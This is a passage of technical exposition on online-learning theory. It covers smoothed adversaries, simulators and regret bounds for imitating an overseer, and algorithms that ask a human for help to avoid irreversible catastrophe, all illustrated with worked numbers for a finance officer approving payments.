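For an officer who follows no limit exactly, Haghtalab and colleagues bound the regret by roughly √(T·d·log(T/(dσ))) and prove a nearly matching lower bound. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the upper bound is about 370 in the payments example. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with smooth cases and a class of finite VC dimension, no imitator whose queries grow more slowly than T can be guaranteed to make no mistakes.

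### Twenty features

A σ of 0.01 is plausible when a case is a single number. Suppose instead that the officer scores 20 features of each payment, that the base distribution is uniform over all their combinations, and that for some months every case falls in the lower half of the range on every feature. This restriction is mild for any one feature, but payments that meet it on all 20 have a probability of only 2^−20 under the base distribution. So σ can be at most 2^−20, and 1/σ is at least 1,048,576. The 1/σ term alone then puts the bound above a million mistakes, which makes it useless to a company with 10,000 payments.

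An imitator that knows the base distribution can avoid this term by using a finer list. For scoring rules with d = 21 and ε = σ/T, the weighted vote makes at most about 1,960 mistakes in 10,000 cases and about 2,290 in a million, if the officer's rule is fixed in advance. The imitator does not need to know σ precisely, because preparing for a σ half as large adds only about 51 mistakes to the bound. But the cover used for 10,000 cases can contain 10^244 policies, and the imitator must know the probability of every combination of features under the base distribution to construct it.

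The imitator can hedge between several base distributions, such as one for each month, which helps a little. The average of the 12 is also a base distribution, with σ divided by 12. *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (2023) gives a bound of order d·log(KT/σ) for K known distributions, so using 12 distributions instead of one adds less than 4 to the logarithm.

### An unknown base distribution

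If the imitator knows only that some base distribution exists, it cannot write down the cover in advance. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024) studied the naive imitator that acts on whatever policy fits the past answers in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*. They showed that if the overseer is in the class and the cases are smooth, this imitator's mistakes grow roughly like √T. With independent cases, its mistakes would grow only like log T.

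*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) extended this to overseers outside the class. Its algorithm, R-Cover, builds covers from the cases it has already seen and has regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. Blanchard also proved that no algorithm can do much better. For each d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every imitator can be made to err at least (1/12)·√(dT(1 − σ)/σ) times, or T/24 times if that is fewer, even when the overseer's policy is in the class.

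A supplier who probes for the officer's limit shows where the square root comes from. Most of the time the supplier sends a routine amount, but with probability q it sends an exact amount in the middle of the remaining gap. Smoothness requires the base distribution to give each of these exact amounts a probability of at least σq. The supplier uses about qT of them, and their probabilities cannot total more than 1, so q can be at most about 1/√(σT). The supplier can therefore make about √(T/σ) probes, or 1,000 in the payments example, and the imitator will be wrong about half of them. An imitator given the base distribution could predict where the probes would fall.

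In the 20-feature example, Blanchard's lower bound is much worse for the imitator. With d = 21 and σ = 2^−20, the smaller of the two terms is T/24 until T reaches about 88 million. For the hardest class of that dimension, the imitator may therefore be wrong in one case out of 24 for the first 88 million cases. Its average error eventually goes to zero, but few overseers will make that many decisions.

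*Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) shows how far the smoothness assumption can be weakened. It replaces the factor 1/σ with any function ρ that goes to zero, so that sets with a tiny probability under the base distribution must still have a small probability under the adversary's. If the adversary's distributions satisfy this condition, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable. Otherwise, learning fails even for some class of limits, though that class may put the cases in an unusual order.

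The proof of the second half reuses the binary search. When the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, and the adversary can hit each one with at least some fixed probability ε. One can order these regions like the fractions, with another region always between any two, and hide the overseer's limit among them. The adversary then forces mistakes in a fixed share of all cases.

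This result concerns distributions that must work for every class at once. A particular class may be learnable under weaker restrictions. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) characterizes which combinations of policies and distributions are learnable. For linear scoring rules, it shows that a single imitator can handle every learnable family of distributions without being told which one it faces.

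### Faster algorithms

R-Cover and the weighted vote are impractical for large classes because they have to track too many policies. An imitator can rely on a fitting routine instead, but the penalty for doing so can be exponential against an unrestricted adversary. The penalty is much smaller when cases are smooth. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that calls the routine only twice per case, if it can sample from the base distribution. Its regret is about 1/√σ times what it would be with independent cases. That factor is 10 when σ is 0.01, but 1,024 in the 20-feature example.

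In October 2026, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, removed the need to know the base distribution. For each new case, their imitator does the following:

1. It attaches a fresh random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every past case. The number acts as a bonus or a penalty for approving that case.
2. It asks the fitting routine for the policy with the best total score, counting both the officer's answers and the random numbers.
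3. It acts on that policy.

The noise matters because the policy that best fits the raw record can change completely after a single answer, and an adversary can exploit such jumps. The algorithm calls the routine once per case and does not need to know σ or the horizon either. Its regret is of order d·√(T/σ), which is √d times the optimum, or about 4.6 times for the 20-feature scoring rules. (The paper credits the AI model GPT-6 Astra with proposing this version of the algorithm.)

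In a related model, the cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, but an adversary chooses the right answers. This would fit an ordinary stream of invoices and an officer whose answers follow no rule. Until 2026, efficient algorithms for this model had regret of order T^(3/4), while the best possible order was √T. For 10,000 cases, these are 1,000 and 100. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, closed most of the gap for an adversary whose answers must come from a known class. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, then closed it for all adversaries, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm uses the same kind of bell-curve noise and one optimization call per case, and their result settles a problem open since 2012.

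Some overseers answer with a number, such as a credit limit for a new customer. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, show that regret of order √(dT/σ) is achievable here too with an unknown base distribution, where d is now a version of the VC dimension for numerical answers. Their algorithm is not efficient. They also found that, for linear rules with at least two ingredients, regret grows like log T if the cases are independent draws, but like √T whenever σ is below 1.

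### Simulators in place of smoothness

Smoothness restricts the adversary in every round. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the sequence of cases as a whole. Each case may depend on all earlier ones in any way and may be as exact as a binary search requires. The imitator has a *simulator*, a program that generates complete sequences of cases with roughly the same probabilities as in the real one. Nature draws the real sequence before the first decision, and the overseer's policy is already fixed by then, so the model excludes a supplier of cases who reacts to the imitator.

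The imitator pools cases from N simulated sequences and lists every pattern of answers that the policy class allows on them. It derives one policy from each pattern and lets these policies take a weighted vote. This is the covering argument again, with simulated cases replacing knowledge of the base distribution. For an overseer in a class of VC dimension d, the regret is at most of order

$$d\log T+\frac{dT}{N}+d\cdot\mathrm{KL}+\frac{T\cdot\mathrm{KL}}{\log(1+N/T)}$$

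The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the simulator's inaccuracy in bits. A KL of 3 means the simulator assigns real sequences, on a geometric average, an eighth of their true probability.

With an exact simulator, KL is zero and N = T sequences are enough. For a payment limit and 10,000 cases, the bound is then about 13, ignoring constants, the same as for an imitator that is given all the amounts in advance. But small inaccuracies in the simulator can make the bound much larger. If KL is 1 and the imitator draws a million sequences, the last term is about 1,500. Reducing it to 100 would take about 10^34 sequences. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this effect is unavoidable for some classes.

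Their most general result assumes only that some computer program could generate the cases within a known time limit, polynomial in T. Instead of a simulator built for the particular process, the imitator can use a universal simulator, which essentially picks a program at random and runs it. It picks a given K-bit program with probability roughly 2^−K, so it never underestimates the probability of a sequence by much more than a factor of 2^K. A single algorithm therefore achieves sublinear regret for every such process, and it runs in polynomial time when the VC dimension is fixed.

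The constant in this bound is so large that the result only shows what is possible in principle. The regret is of order d·log T + d·2^(K + 2·log K), where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the process in time. For a payment limit, where d = 1, and a program of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, the second term is about 10^34. An algorithm allowed exponential running time replaces that term with d·K, which is 100 in the same example.

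All of these bounds require the overseer's policy to be in the class. Without that assumption, an imitator that can draw only complete sequences may fail at payment limits, however many it draws and even if the simulator is exact. Suppose the range of amounts consists of a trillion narrow bands, and the officer has a different limit in each. The real sequence picks a band at random and then performs a binary search for the limit in that band. A million simulated sequences will almost certainly come from other bands, so they reveal nothing about this one, and the imitator is wrong about half the time. Yet one limit, placed in the right band, would have matched every answer the officer gave. The regret is therefore about T/2. (If the officer had a single limit, it would lie in only one of the trillion bands, and in any other band all the answers would be the same.)

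The imitator can recover if the simulator can continue from the cases so far, as a language model continues a text. In the example, a continuation shows whether the search goes up or down next, which reveals the officer's answer to the present case. Voitovych and colleagues prove that such a simulator allows a regret of order √(dT·(1 + KL)) for any overseer whose answers follow a fixed rule, whether or not that rule is in the class. For a payment limit and 10,000 cases, this expression equals 100 with an exact simulator and 200 with a KL of 3. The number of continuations and the computing time are polynomial in T, given a fitting routine.

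This approach also scales better with the number of features. Voitovych and colleagues consider cases whose n features change from one case to the next according to an unknown linear rule plus random noise of a known size. They construct a single simulator that covers all stable rules of this kind, and the resulting regret is of order √(d·T·n³), up to logarithmic factors. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies n³ by 8, whereas in the half-width box example it would multiply 1/σ by about a million.

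## Why rare questions cannot prevent catastrophe in general

The bounds so far limit how many mistakes an imitator makes, which isn't enough if a single mistake can be fatal. With a good bound, the error rate falls as the horizon grows, but the total number of mistakes can keep rising. Suppose an imitator makes √T mistakes over T payments, and each mistake has a 1 percent chance of bankrupting the company. Over 100 payments it makes 10 mistakes, and the company has a 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, chance of surviving. Over 10,000 payments it makes 100 mistakes, and the chance of survival falls to about 37 percent. Over a million payments the error rate is only 0.1 percent, but that amounts to 1,000 mistakes, and the chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000.

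A catastrophe here is an error that later good decisions cannot repair. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Likewise, correct payments do not bring back a bankrupt company. A serious medical error can be a catastrophe in this sense, as can a disaster on the scale of a whole society. Most learning theory excludes such errors by assuming that actions do not affect later cases, that every effect is reversible, or that the environment resets from time to time. A learner can then safely try everything and see what works.

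### The chance of surviving every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues drop these assumptions and change the objective. In round t, each action a in a case x has a payoff μ_t(x, a) between 0 and 1. This is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The imitator's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of its payoffs:

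$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

Because each factor is conditional on survival up to that round, the product is exact even if the risks in different rounds are related.

The imitator's regret is the logarithm of the overseer's product minus the logarithm of its own. Without the logarithms, an imitator could have low regret just because the overseer is also likely to fail. Suppose the overseer survives with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the imitator with a chance of 1 in a million. The imitator is a thousand times less likely to survive, yet the difference between the two chances is less than 0.001, while the difference between their natural logarithms is 6.9. The goal is subconstant regret, so that over a long horizon the imitator survives almost as reliably as the overseer.

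Plaut and colleagues assume that the overseer's payoff never falls below some fixed positive level, which keeps the logarithms finite. They add that a high-stakes application should have an overseer who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps the application should not go ahead. Their results also hold for the plain sum of the differences in payoff, which measures total irreversible damage rather than the chance of one fatal event.

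The imitator never sees any payoffs. A company that approves a dangerous payment and survives learns that it survived, but not whether its chance of surviving was 99 percent or 100 percent. People sometimes notice a close call, but they can hardly infer an exact probability from it. So the imitator gets all its information from queries and none from its own actions.

### Local generalization

A query shows the right action in one case. To use the answer elsewhere, the imitator needs some connection between cases. Plaut and colleagues describe each case by a list of numbers, so that any two cases have a distance, and assume *local generalization*: an action the overseer approved in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Formally, there is a constant L such that for all cases x and x′ and every round t,

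$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where π^m is the overseer's policy. Both payoffs belong to the present case x. One is for the action the overseer would take in x, the other for the action the overseer would take in x′.

Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. Suppose a doctor would ignore a 3 mm spot, and L is 0.05 per millimeter. If the imitator also ignores an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most half a percentage point lower than the doctor's would be. The doctor may well order a biopsy at 3.1 mm. Local generalization allows the right action to differ between two similar cases, as long as copying the action from one to the other does little harm.

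Local generalization fails if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, but it may still hold if the cases are described in a way that places spots just below and just above 3 mm far apart. It also follows from the more familiar condition that the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance, provided the overseer always takes the safest action. Moving from x to x′ makes the overseer's action for x at most L‖x − x′‖ less safe. The overseer's action for x′ is at least as safe at x′, and moving back to x makes it at most L‖x − x′‖ less safe. At x, the action for x′ is therefore at most 2L‖x − x′‖ less safe than the action for x, so local generalization holds with the constant 2L.

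### A million cases and a thousand queries

Local generalization and a perfect overseer are not enough. Theorem 4.1 of Plaut and colleagues concerns imitators whose expected number of queries grows more slowly than T. Every such imitator has unbounded regret in the worst case, even if the cases are independent, uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are the same in every round. If the overseer never causes a catastrophe, the imitator's worst-case chance of survival goes to zero as T grows. (Measured as a plain difference in survival chances, its regret goes to 1.)

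The proof constructs an overseer whose answers reveal as little as possible:

1. Divide the interval into f sections of equal width.
2. Toss a fair coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right everywhere in it. The overseer knows the results and the imitator does not.
3. Give the right action a payoff of 1. Let the wrong action reduce the payoff by L times the distance from the case to the nearest edge of its section.

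The loss from a wrong action is therefore zero at the edge of a section and reaches its maximum, L/(2f), in the middle. Local generalization holds because any case with a different right action lies in another section, at least as far away as the nearest edge. Where two neighboring sections have different right actions, the loss near their common edge is as large as the assumption allows.

One query tells the imitator the right action for a whole section but nothing about any other section. In a section where it has never asked, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time on average. (The coin-tossing officer of the first section tossed a new coin for every payment. This one tosses a coin for each section and then follows a fixed rule.)

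Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of the number of queries and T. With a million cases (T = 1,000,000), at most 1,000 queries and L = 1, this gives √(1,000 × 1,000,000), or about 31,623 sections, each receiving about 32 cases. In the middle of a section, a wrong action has a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance is 1 in 126,000.

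The queries can cover at most 1,000 sections, or about 3 percent of them. That leaves about 968,000 cases in which the imitator must guess, and it guesses wrong in about 484,000. Multiplying 484,000 by 1/126,000 gives about 3.8, so the imitator's chance of surviving is e^(−3.8), or about 2 percent. The overseer always takes the right action and is certain to survive. The imitator's average payoff over all cases is 0.999996.

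Luck makes little difference, because with more than 30,000 independent coins the share of wrong guesses is almost always close to one half. Even if the imitator saw all million cases in advance and spent its queries on the sections with the most to lose, it would have only about a 2.3 percent chance of surviving. If it could instead see its payoffs, it could guess once in each section and switch if the payoff was below 1. It would then make about 15,800 wrong guesses in total and have an 88 percent chance of surviving.

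The formal proof rounds generously at several steps, so for these figures it guarantees only that the imitator's chance of surviving is below about 82 percent. The proof is meant to establish the trend, which is that regret grows at least in proportion to L·√(T/(Q + 1)), where Q is the largest expected number of queries. In this construction, an imitator that asks √T times in T cases has about a 32 percent chance of surviving 10,000 cases, a 2 percent chance of surviving a million, and a 4 in a million chance of surviving 100 million.

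A smaller L makes each mistake less harmful, but it only delays catastrophe. With L = 0.1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the million-case example rises from 2 to 68 percent. It falls back to 2 percent once there are about 94,000 cases per query instead of 1,000.

### How many sections the construction needs

The number of sections determines both how much the imitator can find out and how much a wrong guess costs. Here is the same example, with a million cases and 1,000 queries, for different numbers of sections:

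| Sections | Share the queries can cover | Average chance of catastrophe per wrong action | Imitator's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 1 in 4,000 | 100% |
| 2,000 | half | 1 in 8,000 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 31,623 | 3% | 1 in 126,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 4 million | 88% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 400 million | 99.9% |

The imitator can learn every answer by querying once in each section if there are no more sections than queries. If there are as many sections as cases, it guesses almost every time, but the sections are so narrow that local generalization makes each wrong guess nearly harmless. Half a million mistakes then add up to a regret of only about 0.125, and a longer horizon doesn't increase this total if the number of sections grows with it. The regret can be forced to grow without limit only if the number of sections exceeds the number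 of queries and is still a vanishing share of T. The square root of the product of T and the number of queries meets both conditions whenever the number of queries is sublinear in T.

The table also shows that other choices do far more damage. With twice as many sections as queries, the same reasoning gives a regret of order L·T/Q, without the square root. This is the highest order any construction on this interval can force on a sensible imitator, because the imitator can divide the interval into Q equal cells, ask once in each and copy the answer for the rest of the cell, losing at most L/Q per case. Plaut and colleagues therefore conclude that an imitator facing such overseers must keep asking about a fixed share of all cases, or its chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero.

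The overseers in this construction are very unlike a finance officer. If the cases were payments between 0 and 1,024 dollars, each of the 31,623 sections would be about three cents wide, and such an overseer would approve some sections and refuse others without any pattern. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every overseer who satisfies local generalization, but it doesn't imply that imitating an ordinary officer ends in disaster.

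Since the coins can fall in any combination, the policy class must contain every pattern of actions over the sections. It therefore shatters a set with one case from each section, and its VC dimension is 31,623. The number of sections must exceed the number of queries, which may grow without limit as the horizon grows, so no class with finite VC dimension is rich enough for the adversary to use at every horizon. If the class had VC dimension 1,000, the adversary could make at most 1,000 sections independent, and 1,000 queries would settle them all.

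Theorem 4.1 assumes a perfect overseer, the easiest possible distribution of cases and local generalization, but it doesn't limit the complexity of the overseer's policy. Success therefore requires some such limit. An imitator that asks for help in unfamiliar cases can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and the cases are smooth, or if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

### One exception in a narrow band

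Plaut and colleagues also prove that a simple policy class is not enough without local generalization (Theorem E.2 in the published paper, E.3 in an earlier version). The cases are again independent and uniform, the mildest kind of smoothed adversary (σ = 1). The overseer takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else, so the class has VC dimension 2. An example is an officer who approves only amounts between two limits. The payoff is 1 if the imitator matches the overseer and 0 otherwise, which makes every mistake fatal.

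The adversary divides the range into sections as before and hides the overseer's interval in one of them, chosen at random. With 31,623 sections and 1,000 queries, the imitator has at most a 3.2 percent chance of asking about that section in time. An answer of 0 anywhere else rules out only one section. If the imitator never asks in the hidden section and always takes action 0, it fails as soon as a case arrives there, and about 32 of the million cases will. If it tries action 1 in a section where it hasn't asked, it has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right. The overseer again survives for certain, while the imitator's overall chance of survival is about 3 percent and goes to zero as T grows if the number of queries is sublinear.

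An imitator that always took action 0 would match this overseer in 99.997 percent of cases. The problem would be easy in ordinary online learning, where an imitator sees the right answer after every round and can recover from its mistakes. It would make very few mistakes in that setting, but here the first one is catastrophic.

The number of sections must again be larger than the number of queries and smaller than T, but the reason for the upper limit is now different. The hidden section must be wide enough for at least one case to fall in it, although mistakes no longer become less harmful as the section gets narrower.

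The form of the queries also matters. The overseer could describe the hidden interval in one sentence, but a query reveals only the right action in the current case. For the overseer in Theorem 4.1, a description would help little, because it would have to list 31,623 unrelated coin tosses.

Local generalization fails here because two cases on either side of the interval's edge can be arbitrarily close, yet using one case's action in the other loses the full payoff of 1, so no constant L is large enough. Suppose instead that a wrong action reduced the payoff only by the distance to the nearest edge of the section, as in the earlier construction with L = 1. The imitator that always takes action 0 would still be wrong about 32 times, but its total chance of catastrophe would be only about 1 in 4,000.

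An imitator that asks rarely therefore needs an assumption that limits the harm of a mistake or lets it recognize when one is likely, even if the overseer's rule contains only two numbers. Local generalization is one such assumption. Plaut and colleagues suggest that Bayesian inference, in which the imitator assigns probabilities to the possible policies or environments and updates them as it learns, might replace it. They avoided Bayesian inference because the calculations can become intractable in complex environments.

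## Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

The overseers in the impossibility proofs either followed rules too complicated to learn or worked where every mistake was fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, proves that an imitator can succeed if it faces neither problem. The proof assumes local generalization and an overseer whose policy belongs to a class the imitator could learn if mistakes were harmless (finite VC dimension with smooth cases, or finite Littlestone dimension). As the horizon grows, the algorithm's total regret and the share of cases in which it asks for help both go to zero.

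In a summary for non-specialists, Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm mostly behaves like an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help in situations very different from its earlier experience.

### One round of the algorithm

Before the first case arrives, the imitator replaces the policy class with a finite list of policies that covers it. Each listed policy starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the imitator does the following:

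1. With a small probability p, it asks the overseer, whatever the case looks like. It lowers the weight of every listed policy that disagrees with the answer and takes the overseer's action.
2. Otherwise it picks a listed policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and treats that policy's action as a proposal.
3. It searches its stored answers for a case within a fixed radius of the present one in which the overseer took the proposed action. If it finds one, it carries out the proposal.
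4. If it finds none, it asks the overseer, takes the overseer's action, and stores the case with the answer.

Suppose the radius is 10 cents and the proposal is to approve a payment of $612.40. The imitator goes ahead if it has stored an approval at $612.35, even if it has also stored a refusal at $612.38, which proves that $612.40 is over the officer's limit. Approving is then a mistake, but the officer approved a payment only five cents smaller, so by local generalization the mistake can do little harm. A stored refusal alone would not be enough, however close, because it gives no information about how safe it is to approve.

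### Few mistakes, and each of them cheap

Suppose a million payments are drawn independently and spread evenly between 0 and 1,024 dollars, and an officer's limit can be any real number. Suppose also that L is 0.001 per dollar, so copying the officer's answer from a payment one dollar away lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 1 in 1,000. For this horizon, the settings Plaut and colleagues recommend are a random query in one round out of ten and a radius of about 10 cents. A list of 10,000 limits, also about 10 cents apart, can serve as the cover.

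The weights and the random queries limit the number of wrong proposals. A bound from Russo, Celli and colleagues implies that the imitator makes, on average, at most 2·ln N/p² (here about 1,840) more wrong proposals than the best of the N listed policies. The best listed limit differs from the officer's on at most 100 payments on average, so the imitator makes at most about 1,940 wrong proposals on average.

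Under the distance check, the imitator carries out a proposal only if the officer took the same action on a payment within 10 cents of the present one, so a wrong proposal adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. All 1,940 together add at most about 0.2, so if the officer is certain to avoid catastrophe, the imitator has at least an 80 percent chance of avoiding it.

The imitator needs both safeguards. Without the distance check, any of the 1,940 mistakes could be fatal. If it skipped the vote and just copied the nearest stored answer, it might be slightly wrong in every case. A loss of 1 in 10,000 in each of a million cases adds up to 100, which is too large a total to provide any guarantee.

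The forced queries in step 4 also need a limit. If the proposal was right and the imitator still had to ask, it had no stored case with the same answer within 10 cents. Approvals stored in this way are therefore more than 10 cents apart, and so are refusals, which leaves room for only about 10,000 of them between 0 and 1,024 dollars. If the proposal was wrong, the query counts toward the 1,940. (Counting all stored cases together would not work, because an approval and a refusal can be arbitrarily close.)

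A longer horizon calls for a smaller radius and rarer random queries:

| | One million payments | One billion payments |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 100,000 | 31.6 million |
| Forced queries, at most | 12,000 | 1.03 million |
| Share of cases with a query | 11% | 3.3% |
| Wrong proposals, at most | 1,940 | 28,600 |
| Cost of each, at most | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total added chance of catastrophe, at most | 0.2 | 0.03 |

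The number of mistakes grows with the horizon, but the cost of each one falls faster.

When there are more than two actions, the imitator runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy learns whether the overseer would take that action. This multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions.

### Two reductions

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues split the argument into two reductions, each of which turns any algorithm that solves an easier problem into one that solves a harder problem. The designer can then choose the learning algorithm freely. (A third reduction covers imitators whose actions affect later cases.)

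The first reduction gives the bound (T/k)·R(k) from the first section. It runs a full-feedback algorithm only on the roughly k rounds with random queries, so the algorithm learns as if the horizon were k. Smooth cases remain smooth when sampled randomly. Because the sample is random, the expected number of mistakes over all T rounds is T/k times the expected number in the sample. R(k) is the full-feedback algorithm's mistake bound over k rounds, which is of order d·log k + 1/σ for VC dimension d and smooth cases, or d for Littlestone dimension d.

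For the million payments, with the same 100,000 random queries and the same 10,000 limits, this lowers the bound on wrong proposals from about 1,940 to about 300 and the bound on the added chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.03. The gain comes from realizability. The bound used in *Avoiding Catastrophe* also covers overseers whom no policy matches well, and with its settings a listed policy loses only about 0.7 percent of its weight for a wrong vote. In *Safe Learning*, a policy loses 63 percent, which is reasonable if some policy on the list is almost always right.

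The second reduction adds the distance check. Take any learning algorithm that makes at most k queries and R mistakes on average, and let ε be the radius. The combined imitator then satisfies

$$\text{total loss}\;\le\;L\,\varepsilon\,R,\qquad \text{queries}\;\lesssim\;k+R+\frac{A\,D^{n}}{\varepsilon^{n}}$$

where A is the number of actions, n is the number of numbers that describe a case, and D is the greatest distance between any two cases. The total loss is the plain sum of the differences in payoff. It also limits how far the imitator's chance of survival can fall below the overseer's. For regret measured in logarithms, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff that any action can have.

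The imitator stores the answers to forced queries, but it uses them to update the weights only if it would have made a random query in that round anyway. This is because the bound from the first reduction requires a random sample, and forced queries come disproportionately from unusual cases.

To combine the two reductions, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The result is their Theorem 6:

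$$\text{total loss}=O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \text{queries}=O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+D^{n}\right)\right)$$

For a class of finite Littlestone dimension and an unrestricted adversary, the 1/σ terms disappear.

The choice of learning algorithm is limited. The fast method that Voitovych, Block and colleagues published in October 2026 has regret that grows like √T, so after the first reduction the imitator makes more than √T mistakes. The total loss then goes to zero only if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√T. With two or more features, covering the space at that radius can take at least T forced queries. On these bounds, the fast method is good enough only when a case has a single numerical feature.

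### How the number of features affects the queries

The query exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) is always below 1, so the share of cases with a query goes to zero, but much more slowly when n is large. The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers per case (n) | Queries in a million cases | Horizon at which the share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 100 million |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10^404 |

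The bound in *Avoiding Catastrophe* has the exponent (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives 100,000, 720,000 and 966,000 queries for the same three values of n.

The constants make this problem worse. With ten features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the recommended radius for a million cases is about 0.285. A grid with four values per feature (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) has 4^10 = 1,048,576 points, and any two of them are at least 1/3 apart. An adversary that sends a million different points from this grid forces the imitator to ask the overseer every time, because no case is within the radius of an earlier one. The imitator has to ask far less often if the actual cases fill only a small part of the space.

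The loss bound shrinks as slowly as the share of cases with a query, because it includes that share, T^(−1/(2n+2)), as a factor. For scoring rules with ten features (VC dimension 11) and a million independent cases, the bound is about 82 times L, ignoring constants, so it is useful only if L is well below 0.01.

Other settings for k and ε do not help much. Under these bounds, the loss goes to zero only if the number of queries grows faster than T^(n/(n+1)). For a million cases, that expression is 1,000 for n = 1, 285,000 for n = 10 and 872,000 for n = 100.

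Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large. They say this is because covering a space of many dimensions takes many queries, and because the imitator starts with no data and learns only by asking. They expect that an initial set of recorded decisions could improve the bounds considerably. In the payments example, last year's record would make most routine invoices familiar from the first day, so the imitator would ask the officer mainly about new kinds.

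### Real-valued limits and an unrestricted adversary

An unrestricted adversary can force endless mistakes about a real-valued payment limit, but Plaut and colleagues show in an appendix to *Avoiding Catastrophe* that this need not lead to catastrophe. Their algorithm for cases described by a single number uses neither weights nor a list of policies. With a million payments, it could work like this:

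1. Divide the range from 0 to 1,024 dollars into 10,000 buckets, each about 10 cents wide.
2. Ask the officer about the first payment in each bucket, and copy the answer for later payments in the same bucket.
3. Once a bucket has received 100 payments, split it in half. If a half contains no payment that the officer has answered, ask about the next payment that falls in it.

The imitator can be wrong only in a bucket that contains the officer's limit. With L at 0.001 per dollar, each mistake in a bucket 10 cents wide adds at most about 0.0001 to the total loss, so the 100 payments the bucket can hold before it splits add at most 0.01. After the split, the limit lies in a bucket half as wide, where 100 payments add at most 0.005. Each further split halves this amount, so the total loss never exceeds 0.02, however close to the limit the adversary sets the payments. The imitator makes at most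 50,000 queries.

The adversary can still make about 99 percent of the imitator's decisions wrong by sending every payment to the bucket that contains the limit, always on the opposite side of the limit from the stored answer. Judged by a mistake bound, the imitator would be a complete failure, yet its chance of survival is at most two percentage points below the officer's.

The general theorem counts *segments*, the stretches of the line on which the overseer's action stays the same. A payment limit creates two segments, and a rule that approves only amounts between two limits creates three. For an overseer with at most K segments and cases between 0 and 1, an imitator that starts with g buckets and splits each after T/g cases makes at most 5g queries and has a total loss of at most

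$$\frac{2LKT}{g^{2}}$$

For a single limit, this gives 0.04, because the theorem counts segments rather than the boundaries between them. If g grows a little faster than √T, the loss goes to zero, so the number of queries can grow almost as slowly as √T. The imitator doesn't need K or L as inputs.

The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result. The overseer in that construction tossed a coin for each of 31,623 sections, so it could have nearly as many segments as sections. With 10,000 buckets, the bound for K = 31,623 is about 632, which is too large to guarantee anything. The imitator would need about 795,000 buckets to bring the bound below 0.1, and the bound on queries would then exceed the million cases.

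### What the imitator has to know

The algorithms with a vote need the policy class in advance, because they build their list from it. Plaut and colleagues' *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes this requirement as standard in online learning, and their *Safe Learning* calls it a standard but limiting assumption that later work might relax. Even when the designer knows the class, the list can be too long to use. For scoring rules with ten features and a million cases, it can contain up to about 10^84 policies, and the imitator must update the weight of each one. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest techniques that avoid writing out the list.

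The imitator must also be able to measure how far a new case is from the stored ones. Local generalization depends on how the cases are described numerically, and a suitable description may be hard to find. Plaut and colleagues reply that the imitator needs only a *distance oracle*, a routine that returns the distance from the present case to the nearest stored case with the proposed action. Some description must satisfy local generalization, and the oracle must measure distances in that description, but the imitator needs neither the description itself nor the value of L.

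In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is, could serve this purpose, and note that many such detectors exist. But the proofs require exact distances. *Safe Learning* compares this requirement to having a perfect detector, which it calls a major open problem.

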